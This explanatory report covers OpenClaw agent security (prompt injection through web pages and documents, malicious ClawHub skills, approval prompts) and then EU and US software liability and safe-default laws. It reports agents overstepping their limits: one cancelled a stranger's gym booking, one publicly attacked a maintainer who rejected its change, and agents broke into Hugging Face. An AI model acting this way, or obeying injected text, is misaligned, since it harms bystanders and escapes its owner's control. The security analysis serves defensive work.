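Approving senders doesn't fully control who can influence the agent. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page, email or document, and the agent follows it as if its owner had written it. This can happen even if the owner does nothing wrong. *Why trying to secure OpenClaw is ridiculous*, a post by the security company Aikido, mentions attacks that began when an agent read a Google Doc.

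OpenClaw's developers acknowledge that telling the model to ignore hostile text is not enough to protect it. Version 2.0 marks text from searches, web pages and add-ons as untrusted before the model sees it, but the release notes warn that hostile text can still influence the model. The developers also recommend that owners use the newest and strongest models for any agent with tools, because smaller and cheaper ones are easier to mislead.

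The documentation tells owners to assume that someone can manipulate the model, and to limit the damage. Permissions therefore matter even when the owner trusts everyone who can message the agent, because the agent may read a hostile page. If it can't run commands, see passwords or send messages, whoever wrote the page gains little.

### Malicious add-ons

Owners extend OpenClaw with "skills" and plugins, many from a public registry called ClawHub. A plugin runs inside the gateway, so the developers tell owners to treat it as trusted code. Auth0 reports that researchers found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub early in 2026. By February the number had passed 800, roughly 20 per cent of the registry. The attackers mainly wanted the unencrypted file of keys. These figures count listings, so they don't show how many people installed a malicious skill or lost anything.

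OpenClaw changed its check on new plugins several times during 2026. For a test release dated 31 March, OpenClaw (2026) lists the handling of dangerous code at installation among the changes that could break existing setups.

| Date (2026) | What happened when an owner installed a plugin |
|---|---|
| May | A built-in scan blocked it if there was a critical finding, unless the owner overrode the block |
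| July | OpenClaw had no built-in block, but owners could supply their own check |
| August | A consent screen listed what an external plugin wanted to do |

False alarms may be one reason the block disappeared. ClawHub has its own automated scanner, and its moderators closed more than 700 cases in one month, according to an OpenClaw security post. About 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged. A skill that reads a key and contacts a website may be stealing the key or using it as the owner intended, and the difference is hard to detect automatically.

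The consent screen appears again if an update asks for more access. Plugins that come with OpenClaw skip the screen, and plugins that the owner had already enabled keep their access. The screen relies on the owner to judge a list of requested powers, but a malicious plugin could request the same powers as an honest one. ClawHub also began to require that installations from GitHub specify the exact version of the code, so that an author can't replace it after someone has reviewed it.

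### The audit command and the outside review

Owners can check their settings with the command "openclaw security audit". It looks for dangerous combinations, such as an agent that has powerful tools and accepts messages from anyone. It also detects when an owner has configured the sandbox but not turned it on.

OpenClaw's audit can fix some of the problems it finds by restricting open group chats to listed people, hiding sensitive details in logs and tightening access to OpenClaw's own files. It does not turn on the sandbox or approval prompts. It reports unrestricted commands only as a general warning, because the developers chose to allow them by default.

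For stricter protection, the documentation offers a "hardened baseline" that owners can paste into their settings. It blocks commands, scheduled jobs and file tools, so the agent can do little except exchange messages. Owners can then restore individual tools for agents they trust. If the baseline were the default, the advice about restoring tools would serve as the "loosening guide" that CISA recommends.

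Strict settings help only if the program enforces them. The security firm Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw in 2026, and OpenClaw's blog lists the audit as completed. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's own account, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, of which two were high severity, 16 medium and six low. Some arose because a restriction did not carry over when one request led to another. In others, OpenClaw checked one resource and then acted on a different one. An owner with strict settings may therefore have had less protection than the settings suggested. According to ClawBeat, OpenClaw has fixed all the issues that needed action.

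OpenClaw's own vulnerability figures leave out much of the danger from permissive settings. Between 10 January and 30 April, people filed 1,309 security reports, of which the project published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. It closed 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical. Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, gives examples of bad reports, including one complaining that an agent able to run commands could run commands. His objection to that report is fair, because the agent is meant to run commands. But the project also rejects reports of prompt injection unless the attacker gets past a login, sandbox or other control. If the owner has no sandbox and requires no approvals, an injected instruction could do serious damage without getting past any such control.

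### Unwanted actions on record

Some of the recorded harm happened without an attacker. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted an OpenClaw agent that was trying to move its owner up the waiting list at an Australian gym. The agent found that the booking website let anyone cancel other people's reservations. It tested this on the person at the top of the list, the cancellation went through, and it told its owner that they had moved from fourth place to third.

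Aikido then tested whether this was a one-off. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026) reports that OpenClaw, using the same language model, got round a seven-day booking limit in nine of ten runs and cancelled another member's booking in two. The behaviour can therefore recur, but ten runs are too few to measure how often, and the true cancellation rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent.

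A sandbox that still allowed web access would not have protected the other gym members, because the agent did the damage through a website. A rule about who may give the agent orders would not have helped either, because the agent was working for its owner. An approval prompt might have helped if it had shown in plain words that the next step would cancel a stranger's booking, but most owners would have learned nothing from a prompt that showed only a line of code.

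In another case, Willison (2026) describes an agent, apparently running on OpenClaw, that submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When the volunteer Scott Shambaugh rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Like the gym member, Shambaugh had no say in the agent's permissions. An owner may reasonably accept a risk to their own files, but these agents harmed other people who had not agreed to any risk.

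Datawhale's online guide to OpenClaw uses four incidents to illustrate four risks: lost instructions, prompt injection, malicious add-ons and abuse of privileges. Instructions are "lost" when an agent stops following a limit its owner gave it in conversation. A limit in the settings is more dependable, because the program applies it even if the model loses the instruction. OpenClaw's settings tool also blocks the agent from loosening the rules on its own commands. That safeguard is weaker when commands run outside a sandbox, because the agent could then try to edit the settings file directly.

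*Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study, is the best-known experiment with permissive settings. Twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found what Steinberger calls "ugly failures". He objects that the researchers presented the results as what ordinary users get, after disabling guardrails, giving the agents administrator powers and broad access to commands, and using no sandbox.

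His objection is only partly convincing. Administrator powers and disabled guardrails make the agents more dangerous than an ordinary installation. But an ordinary installation has no sandbox either, and by May at the latest it also let the agent run any command without approval. The study can't show how much each of these choices contributed.

A better test would give the same tasks and attacks to agents with the default settings, with the sandbox on, with approval prompts and with the hardened baseline. It would need to count both completed tasks and harmful actions. Otherwise the baseline would score well simply because an agent that can't run anything rarely does harm.

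### Do approval prompts work?

Like the most effective warnings, an approval prompt can be specific, and it stops the agent from acting until the owner answers. This lets the owner refuse a mistaken action before it does any harm. A prompt can catch both prompt injections and the agent's own bad decisions, because the owner can refuse an action without knowing why the agent proposed it.

The usual objection to permission prompts is that people approve almost everything. If an agent asks for approval fifty times a day and forty-nine requests are harmless, its owner may soon stop reading them. The many drone flights in DJI's Enhanced Warning Zones suggest that requiring a click does not guarantee caution.

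A high approval rate does not prove that prompts are useless, though. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are harmful. A careful owner refuses all ten, plus 20 harmless ones that look suspicious. A careless owner refuses 30 harmless requests at random and approves all ten harmful ones. Both approve 97 per cent. To judge prompts, researchers need to know what share of harmful requests people refuse, which they could measure by mixing a few staged harmful requests in with the real ones.

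Permission prompts also take time and require someone to be there. An agent that checks an inbox at three in the morning can't get an answer while its owner is asleep. Agents in Paperclip, an open-source program for running a team of AI agents, started with these prompts disabled. This default is convenient because one agent waiting for an answer can hold up others that need its work, but it also lets a mistake spread to them before anyone checks.

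OpenClaw 2.0 is designed to reduce the number of approval prompts. An owner can approve a recurring job once, see how often the agent has used that permission and withdraw it later. If the job runs a script, OpenClaw checks that the script is the one the owner reviewed, but it can't guarantee that other programs the script relies on haven't changed.

### Other ways to limit an agent

One alternative is to give each agent only the permissions its task requires. OpenClaw's documentation describes a personal agent with full access, a family agent that can read but not change files, and a public agent with no access to files or commands. It also suggests a separate "reader" agent that summarises web pages and emails for the main agent. The reader has no powerful tools, so a hostile page can't make it do much. The page might still influence the main agent through the summary, so using a reader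 reduces the risk of prompt injection but doesn't remove it.

Another option is to keep the agent away from the owner's own computer and accounts. For agents shared within a company, the May documentation recommends a dedicated machine or container with its own browser and accounts, and warns against signing in to personal ones. The United Nations University built something similar for its staff, and according to its *From laptop to organization*, every workspace has an isolated browser, so a malicious site can't reach the user's own machine. Separation protects whatever the agent can't access, but the agent couldn't do the iPad task unless the owner gave it access to the email and messages it needs.

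A downstream project can also supply the restrictions. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a sandbox with limits on files and network connections already in place. The agent can reach a short list of services, and an operator has to approve any others. The operator would probably have had to approve the gym's booking site, but might have done so without foreseeing what the agent would do there. The list includes GitHub and Telegram, which a hijacked agent might use to send data out.

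With automated review, a program makes many of the decisions the owner would otherwise make. OpenClaw 2.0 can review commands automatically and passes them to a person if the result is ambiguous, the review fails or the command hides what it will run. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" that eliminates permission prompts, and users can make it their default.

Review helps most if it leaves people with fewer and more important questions. In the invented example above, suppose a reviewer approves 950 of the 1,000 requests and sends the other 50 to the owner, including eight of the ten harmful ones. About one in six requests the owner sees is now harmful, instead of one in a hundred, so reading them is more worthwhile. But the other two harmful requests run without the owner seeing them. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many of the ten the owner would have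 caught without the reviewer.

### How much access should a personal agent have?

Steinberger says that a system that can run tools, hold credentials and install plugins is never safe by default. He designed OpenClaw for one trusted person per agent, and tells groups to use separate agents and turn on sandboxing. He thinks most of the added security addresses multi-user threats that most owners never face, and that some of it has already taken features away from ordinary users.

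An OpenClaw user quoted in Composio's *OpenClaw is a Security Nightmare Dressed Up as a Daydream* argues for giving agents access on the grounds that all delegation involves risk. A human assistant could run off with a credit card, have a computer stolen or fall for an impostor, yet people still hire assistants. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands an agent with no risk. The comparison is weaker for prompt injection, because few human assistants would obey an order hidden in a web page, and a single page can mislead thousands of agents running the same software.

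Critics begin with how much access the agent has. Aikido says that OpenClaw gives an assistant the same permissions as its user, and mentions a 28-page hardening guide. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) lists reading and writing files, shopping and sending email among the agent's powers. *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, November 2026) puts the agent in the same category as companies' administrator accounts. Aikido and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so they have an interest in raising alarm, but OpenClaw's own documentation confirms how much an agent may do.

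Assuming a single trusted owner justifies not asking for a password with every order. It doesn't justify letting the agent run any command after reading a stranger's web page, because the page may be unsafe even if the owner is trustworthy. The iPad task also needs fewer permissions than the default grants, since searching email and sending a message don't require permission to run arbitrary programs on the computer.

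The default has mattered more since version 2.0, which cut much of the configuration and moved the rest out of the initial setup. New owners reach their first conversation sooner and have probably seen fewer of these settings by then. OpenClaw could start them with narrow permissions and offer more when a task first needs them, a simpler version of the staged unlocking in AndroidAPS. In May, its documentation advised owners to begin with the smallest access that works and widen it as they gained confidence, but the defaults for commands and most file tools start with broad access.

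## Who answers for the harm: licence disclaimers and product liability

An OpenClaw owner who keeps the default permissions may lose files to a mistaken command, and so may a relative who stores photographs on the same computer. If either asked for compensation, the developers would point to the "as is" disclaimer in their licence. Nearly all open-source licences have one, stating that the software comes without warranty and that the author is not liable for damage. The disclaimer can protect a volunteer against a business that uses the code, but it is much weaker against an injured stranger. From 9 December 2026, European Union rules will stop commercial suppliers from relying on it against people their products injure.

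### What the licences disclaim

OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, which offers no warranty, meaning no promise about quality or fitness for a purpose. The licence also disclaims liability "in an action of contract, tort or otherwise". Tort law deals with wrongs between people who may have no contract, such as a careless driver and a pedestrian, so the disclaimer is meant to exclude claims from strangers too.

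Marlin uses the GNU General Public License (GPL), whose third version has a longer disclaimer. The user takes on "the entire risk as to the quality and performance" of the program, and the authors accept no liability for damage, including lost data. Both clauses apply only as far as the law allows. Under another clause, a court that can't apply them as written should use the local rule closest to a complete waiver of liability.

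A disclaimer works best against someone who accepted the licence containing it. A printer manufacturer that copies the Marlin firmware clearly did, because Marlin's licence, the GPL, is its only permission to copy the code. The printer's buyer may never see the licence, and the GPL doesn't require anyone to accept it just to run the program. A neighbour whose flat burns in a fire started by the printer hasn't accepted the licence, and no agreement between the software's author and the printer's owner can waive the neighbour's rights.

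Even people who agreed to the disclaimer may keep some claims. In Germany, for example, a supplier's standard terms can't exclude liability for physical injuries that its negligence causes. But if the disclaimer fails, the injured person still needs a legal ground for holding the author responsible.

### The argument for holding the user responsible

Many developers would defend the disclaimer as fair, whatever its legal force. Their argument runs as follows:

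1. The author can't know how people will use the tool.
2. The user controls the setting that would prevent the harm.
3. The author is unpaid.
4. Whoever understands the risk, controls it and benefits from the tool should answer for it.
5. The user should therefore answer for the harm.

The first premise is partly true, since MongoDB's developers couldn't know whether a server would hold test data or medical records. But authors only need to foresee the kind of harm, and they often do. Marlin's volunteers wrote their heating check because they knew that sensors fall out. Anyscale told users to keep Ray inside a controlled network, so it evidently knew what could happen outside one. The premise is more convincing for deliberate misuse of a general tool, such as the use of ArduPilot in an attack.

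The second premise holds only if the setting exists and the user knows about it. Some Wanhao printers had no heating check to turn on. The OpenClaw owners who put a proxy in front of their gateway had kept the safe setting and probably thought they were still protected. The author also controlled the setting first, by choosing its default. But users who knowingly switch off a protection are in a much weaker position to blame the author.

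The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should generally fall on whoever can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. Suppose a project would need 40 hours to build a safe default, while 10,000 users would each need half an hour, or 5,000 hours in total, to find and change an unsafe one. The project can prevent the harm with far less work. But if the safe default breaks the program for 6,000 users, and each spends an hour undoing it, the total for the safe default rises to 6,040 hours. The project may then have good reason to leave the choice to users, unless those who never change the unsafe setting would suffer or cause serious harm.

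Lack of pay is a better reason to spare an author from strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. A business can insure itself and raise its prices to cover the cost, but a volunteer who charges nothing can't, and might withdraw the code along with its safety fixes. Lack of pay doesn't excuse carelessness, though, since an unpaid driver who carelessly hits a pedestrian may still have to pay damages. The argument also doesn't apply to a company that sells the volunteer's code or employs people to write its own.

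Even if the first three premises were true, they would mainly justify making users bear their own losses. They don't explain why a neighbour should go without compensation if the user has no money or insurance.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

EU lawmakers accepted the argument about unpaid authors but gave much less weight to the user's control. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an injured person must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

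The directive covers products first placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, notes that the original text had "after 9 December" and that the EU has since corrected it. The old directive of 1985 covers products from before 9 December, so under the original wording neither directive would have covered products first supplied on that day.

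#### Which software counts

Software is a product under the directive, whether it comes on a device or runs in the cloud. So are digital manufacturing files, which contain the information a machine needs to make an object. A commercial publisher of a gun file could therefore be liable if a faulty design made the gun burst in the hands of the person who made it. A gun that worked as designed and wounded someone else would probably not count as defective.

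According to the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that guide courts in applying it, "mere source code" is not a product (reproduced in EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, 2024). The distinction fits Marlin, because someone has to compile its code into firmware before a printer can use it. It is harder to apply to languages such as Python, where the computer runs the same text that people read. No court has ruled on this, because the new rules don't yet apply to any product.

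The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting code in a public repository doesn't normally count as commercial, and neither does supply by a non-profit organisation. Supply does count as commercial if the supplier charges a price or takes users' personal data in exchange, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The Free Software Foundation Europe welcomed the exemption in *CRA & PLD* (2024) because it protects individual developers and non-profit work.

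The directive is harder to apply to companies that give software away. A firm may publish a free database and earn its money from support or a hosted edition. Under the directive, supply can be commercial even when it is free of charge, so the lack of a price doesn't show that the supply is non-commercial. The recital on open source mentions neither donations nor support contracts.

A business that builds a volunteer's code into its product is liable for defects in that code, and the volunteer is not. The seller of a printer like the Anet A8 couldn't avoid liability by blaming free firmware. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists, the company that stores and ships the product may be liable.

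#### Could a default be a defect?

Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its design, instructions and reasonably foreseeable use, including some misuse. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The directive doesn't mention default settings, but a court could therefore treat a dangerous default as a defect even if the manual includes instructions to change it.

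A safer default in a later version does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. Otherwise, companies might delay improvements for fear of creating evidence against themselves. The recital on learning systems may matter more for AI agents, because under it a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

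Courts must presume a defect if the injured person shows that the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or if the company fails to hand over relevant evidence. The company can try to rebut the presumption. It can't use a contract to limit its liability to the injured person, so an "as is" clause is no defence against that person's claim. An attack that exploits the defect doesn't reduce the company's liability either. A court may reduce an award if the injured person was careless, for instance by ignoring a safety update.

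#### Which losses count

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property of any value, except the defective product itself and property used only for work. The rule for data is stricter, and people can't claim for files they use even partly for work. They may also have no loss to claim if they have a backup. Leaked data, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses are not enough on their own to support a claim.

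Only individuals can claim compensation, so these rules would have excluded most victims of the MongoDB ransom attacks, whose databases typically served organisations. They also offer little protection to the strangers in the OpenClaw incidents. The directive does not cover the loss of a place on a gym's waiting list, and it covers harm from an insulting blog post only if the post causes a recognised psychological injury.

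### Which countries are ready

National parliaments have to turn the directive into law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress.

In Germany, the government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), follows the directive in exempting volunteers whose code a manufacturer builds into a product. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) gives 8 October as the date of the parliamentary vote. The law passed that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). By 1 December, Nicolas (2026) had told German readers in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that they could soon claim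 compensation for lost data.

Austria was later. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that consultation on a draft had ended on 12 November but the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so where the national law is late, claimants may have to seek compensation from the state or rely on the old rules, which courts should interpret in line with the new directive as far as they can.

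National laws will also differ on some points. The law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) compared the published drafts and found that most, though not Finland's, let a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time.

The European Parliament at first wanted to exempt small software companies from liability where another business would be liable, according to its *New Product Liability Directive*. The final directive only lets them agree with a manufacturer that it won't try to recover its costs from them. The German and Slovak drafts left that provision out, and the German government said existing contract law made it unnecessary.

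### One program, three suppliers

In this invented example, an unpaid hobbyist publishes a free program that runs a 3D printer and stores the printer owner's files. By default, the heating check is off, and the program deletes the oldest files when the disk is full. A printer company builds the program into its machines. A hosting firm runs the program online and sells accounts under its own brand. Both companies begin selling in 2027 in a country that has adopted the directive, and a court finds both defaults defective.

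| Event | Loss | Amount | Who must pay under the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer fire | Neighbour's medical treatment | €8,000 | Printer company |
| Printer fire | Owner's furniture | €3,000 | Printer company |
| Printer fire | The printer itself | €300 | Nobody |
| Printer fire | Lathe used only for the owner's business | €5,000 | Nobody |
| Deleted files | Recovering family photographs | €600 | Hosting firm |
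| Deleted files | Rebuilding customer records | €2,000 | Nobody |

The printer company owes €11,000 of the €16,300 lost in the fire, and the hosting firm owes €600 of the €2,600 lost through deletion. The hobbyist owes nothing under the directive. If the printer company tried to recover its €11,000 from the hobbyist, the "as is" clause should help the hobbyist, because the company took the code on those terms. A firm that only rented out an empty server would be in a different position from this hosting firm, because the customer would have chosen and installed the program.

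Suppose the printer company had released an update that turned on the heating check, and the owner had carelessly ignored it. A court that put a quarter of the blame on the owner could cut the furniture payment to €2,250. The company would still owe the neighbour the full €8,000, because the neighbour had not been careless. National law might let the company recover part of that sum from the owner.

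The neighbour would be worse off if the owner had downloaded the program from the hobbyist and installed it on a printer that came without it, because no supplier of the program would be liable under the directive. The neighbour would have to show that the printer itself was defective, perhaps because it lacked a fuse, or prove under national law that the owner or the hobbyist had been careless.

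### The dispute over AI liability

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but courts could sometimes have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

In October 2026 the European Parliament argued over whether to bring it back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a law that would also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU's AI Act already provided a full set of rules. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that Commission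 vice-president Henna Virkkunen had also been defending the Act as sufficient.

Van Sparrentak has identified a gap in the law. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Product Liability Directive may not cover an agent that a company is still testing, because the agent may not yet be on the market, and a business it breaks into can't claim under the directive anyway. The AI Act allows regulators to fine companies, but a fine doesn't compensate the victim. Kokalari's side has a stronger case on prevention, because parts of the AI Act have yet to take effect and nobody can judge how much harm they will prevent.

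### How American courts treat software

The United States has no equivalent federal law. State courts developed most of its product liability rules for physical goods sold by businesses, and they have been reluctant to apply them to information. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product, but suggested in passing that software might be one if it failed to do what its designers intended.

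More recent rulings have focused on the feature that allegedly caused the harm. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the suicide of a 14-year-old user proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas in its conversations, but did not decide whether it was defective. An unsafe default would fit this approach fairly well, since it is a design choice.

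American sellers must also warn about foreseeable dangers that aren't obvious to users. But a warning does not excuse a seller who could reasonably have chosen a safer design, according to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of the law. A disclaimer doesn't defeat a valid claim for physical injury from a new product either. These rules apply to commercial suppliers. Someone suing a volunteer would usually have to prove negligence, including that the volunteer owed them a duty of care.

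Claiming for deleted business files is harder, because courts usually leave purely financial losses to contract law, where an "as is" clause has the most force.

A seller can be liable to bystanders even when the user was mostly to blame. In August 2025 a Miami jury considered a crash in which a Tesla driver using Autopilot had looked away to find his dropped phone. The car hit two people standing beside a parked vehicle, killing one and seriously injuring the other. The jury found the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly as punishment.

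The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers for unsafe design or inadequate warnings. A California law, AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The owner of a self-hosted agent could therefore not use that defence.

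### Comma.ai's cancelled driving device

In 2016 the start-up comma.ai planned to sell the comma one, a $999 device that would help certain cars steer, accelerate and brake themselves. On 27 October the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, sent the company a list of questions and urged it to delay sales until it could ensure the device was safe. Comma.ai had said the driver remained responsible, but the regulator replied that this was not enough, because some drivers were likely to use the device beyond its intended purpose.

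The company's founder, George Hotz, cancelled the device the next day, saying he would rather build technology than deal with regulators and lawyers. About a month later, comma.ai released its driving software, openpilot, under the MIT licence, along with plans for the hardware. The project's notice describes openpilot as research software, not a product, and makes users responsible for obeying local laws.

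The letter came from a regulator rather than an injured person, so the episode is only indirect evidence about liability. But it suggests that legal pressure on a seller can shift a hazard elsewhere instead of removing it. The company no longer sold that device, but people could build their own and test it on public roads, where other drivers hadn't agreed to the risk. It is unknown whether this caused more or fewer crashes than selling the comma one would have.

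Comma.ai later sold devices onto which buyers installed openpilot themselves. Separating the hardware from the software might not protect a seller under the new EU directive. Its recitals give the example of a smart television whose maker presents it as including a video app, even though the buyer has to download the app from another company's website. The maker is liable for defects in the app. A seller who presented driving software as part of a device would probably be liable too, but merely allowing buyers to install it would not be enough.

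### Has liability made defaults safer?

There seems to be no direct evidence that the threat of liability has made an open-source project choose a safer default. The best-documented changes began with a complaint in MongoDB's case, a faulty printer in Marlin's and reported flaws in OpenClaw's. Printer companies also had their reputations to protect. Fear of lawsuits may have influenced some of them, but they had little reason to say so.

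Polymer80, a commercial seller of gun kits, changed what it offered when it settled a lawsuit brought by Los Angeles. But the city was enforcing its laws against the seller of a physical product, so the case is poor evidence of whether a lawsuit would lead a volunteer to change a setting.

Researchers could use the new directive to find out, by recording the defaults on printers and self-hosted programs sold in the EU before and after December 2026 and comparing them with versions sold elsewhere. Companies that ship the same firmware worldwide would make the comparison harder, because any improvement would reach both groups. The directive also requires a public database of final appeal judgments and a Commission report by 9 December 2030 on the rules' costs, benefits and effect on the availability of insurance.

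## Laws that require safe settings

A law can require a safe setting before a product goes on sale, and a regulator can enforce it without waiting for someone to be hurt. Compensation comes only after the harm, and only if the injured person can find a supplier and prove a loss. Such a law matters most when no single supplier caused the harm. If 100,000 hijacked cameras knock a website offline, its owner can hardly sue the maker of each one. But lawmakers have to decide in advance what counts as safe, and their rule burdens careful suppliers as well as careless ones.

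Laws that require safe settings differ in how precisely they specify them. Password laws ban one particular default. American radio rules also require manufacturers to stop owners from undoing a setting. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires secure defaults in general and leaves manufacturers to work out what that means for their products.

### Default passwords after Mirai

In 2016 the Mirai botnet spread by trying about 60 common username and password pairs on cameras, video recorders and routers. Many manufacturers had given every unit of a model the same password. Many owners never changed it, and on some cameras they couldn't because it was fixed in the firmware. In October attackers used Mirai against Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and for much of a day many people could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other large sites.

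California passed SB 327 in 2018, and it took effect in January 2020. The law requires makers of internet-connected devices to include "reasonable" security features. If people can log in to a device from outside its local network, the maker can meet the law's password requirement by giving each unit its own password or by making the owner set a new one before first use. Only government lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can enforce the law.

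The United Kingdom's product security regime, in force since 29 April 2024, is stricter. It bans shared default passwords on most consumer devices that connect to the internet or a network. Each password must be unique to the product or chosen by the user, and manufacturers can't number them in sequence. Manufacturers must also publish a contact for security reports and state how long they will supply updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

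A unique password almost completely defeats Mirai's original method of trying a list of 60 guesses, because even eight random lower-case letters allow about 209 billion combinations. Forcing owners to choose a password is less reliable, because some will choose one on the list.

It is much harder to show that the laws reduced infections. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) estimated that Mirai peaked at about 600,000 infected devices in November 2016 and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. This was almost three years before California's law took effect, so infections could fall steeply without it. A variant that attacked a flaw in home routers also caused much of the peak, and no password rule would have fixed that flaw.

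Later botnets have relied heavily on such flaws. In 2025 the network company Cloudflare blocked an attack of 29.7 terabits per second from Aisuru, a botnet descended from Mirai. Mirai's 2016 attack on the journalist Brian Krebs's website reached about 0.6 terabits per second. Attacks have grown since the password laws began, though they might have grown faster without the laws.

No one seems to have published a count of new devices with shared passwords before and after either law. Researchers could make one by buying the same models from before and after April 2024, in Britain and in a country without a similar rule. Infection counts will change more slowly, since people keep cameras and routers for years. Both laws cover only physical devices, so neither helps someone who installs a database or an AI agent on their own computer.

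### Wi-Fi routers and weather radar

Wi-Fi shares some of its frequencies around 5 GHz with radar, including the weather radars that warn pilots of dangerous winds near about 45 American airports. A router has to give way to them, using a procedure called dynamic frequency selection:

1. Before using a shared channel, the router listens for 60 seconds.
2. It continues to listen while it is using the channel.
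3. If it detects radar pulses, it leaves the channel within ten seconds.
4. It stays off that channel for at least 30 minutes.

An owner who turns this off gains an uncrowded channel and avoids interruptions. The stray signal can appear as a false streak on the radar picture and hide bad weather, but the owner will never see that picture. The risk falls on pilots and passengers, who can't find out about the setting or change it. No other setting compared here so completely separates the people who benefit from the people who are put at risk.

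In 2009, US agencies began investigating interference with the airport radar in San Juan, Puerto Rico, and found similar problems elsewhere. Much of the interference came from outdoor equipment run by small wireless internet companies rather than from routers in people's homes. Some operators had turned off the equipment's radar detection or changed its settings to use frequencies it was not approved for.

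In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered manufacturers of 5 GHz devices to secure their software so that nobody could use it to operate the radio outside its approved limits. New models had to comply from June 2015. The order was meant to make the safe setting permanent rather than only the default.

Many people feared that this would end the use of OpenWrt, DD-WRT and similar projects, which publish free replacement firmware for routers. Owners install it to gain features or to keep receiving security fixes after the manufacturer stops supplying them. On many cheap routers, one firmware file controls both the radio and everything else, so the cheapest way to protect the radio was to block all outside firmware. The FCC added to the fear in March 2015, when it published guidance that asked manufacturers how they prevented people from installing third-party firmware and gave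 DD-WRT as an example.

After protests from engineers and users, the FCC removed that reference in November and explained that manufacturers had to protect only the radio's limits. Some manufacturers locked all the firmware anyway. In early 2016, TP-Link began to block third-party firmware on routers it sold in the United States. Linksys instead kept the radio's limits separate on some models so that owners could still replace the rest of the firmware.

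In an August 2016 settlement with the FCC, TP-Link paid $200,000 because a country setting on some of its routers let owners exceed American power limits. The company also agreed to work with open-source developers and chip makers so that its routers could accept third-party firmware. The violation concerned 2.4 GHz channels, which weather radar doesn't use, so the case isn't evidence that home routers interfered with it.

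User-installed firmware survived. OpenWrt still publishes new releases, and in 2024 it helped launch its own router, the OpenWrt One. It is unknown how many router models became harder to modify because of the FCC's order. Some have always been unsuitable for such firmware because their chip makers don't publish the necessary code.

It is also unclear whether interference fell. It didn't stop, because in December 2019 the FCC proposed fines of $25,000 each for three internet companies in Puerto Rico whose equipment had disturbed the San Juan radar. Case counts from before and after 2014 would be hard to compare, since the same order reopened the weather radars' frequencies to new Wi-Fi equipment after the FCC had kept them closed for several years. Professional operators caused much of the interference, so inspections and fines aimed at them may have done more to reduce it than locks on home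 routers.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Cyber Resilience Act, covers software and devices that can connect to a device or network. These products must "be made available on the market with a secure by default configuration". A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise only for a product tailor-made for that customer. The user must also be able to reset the product to its original state.

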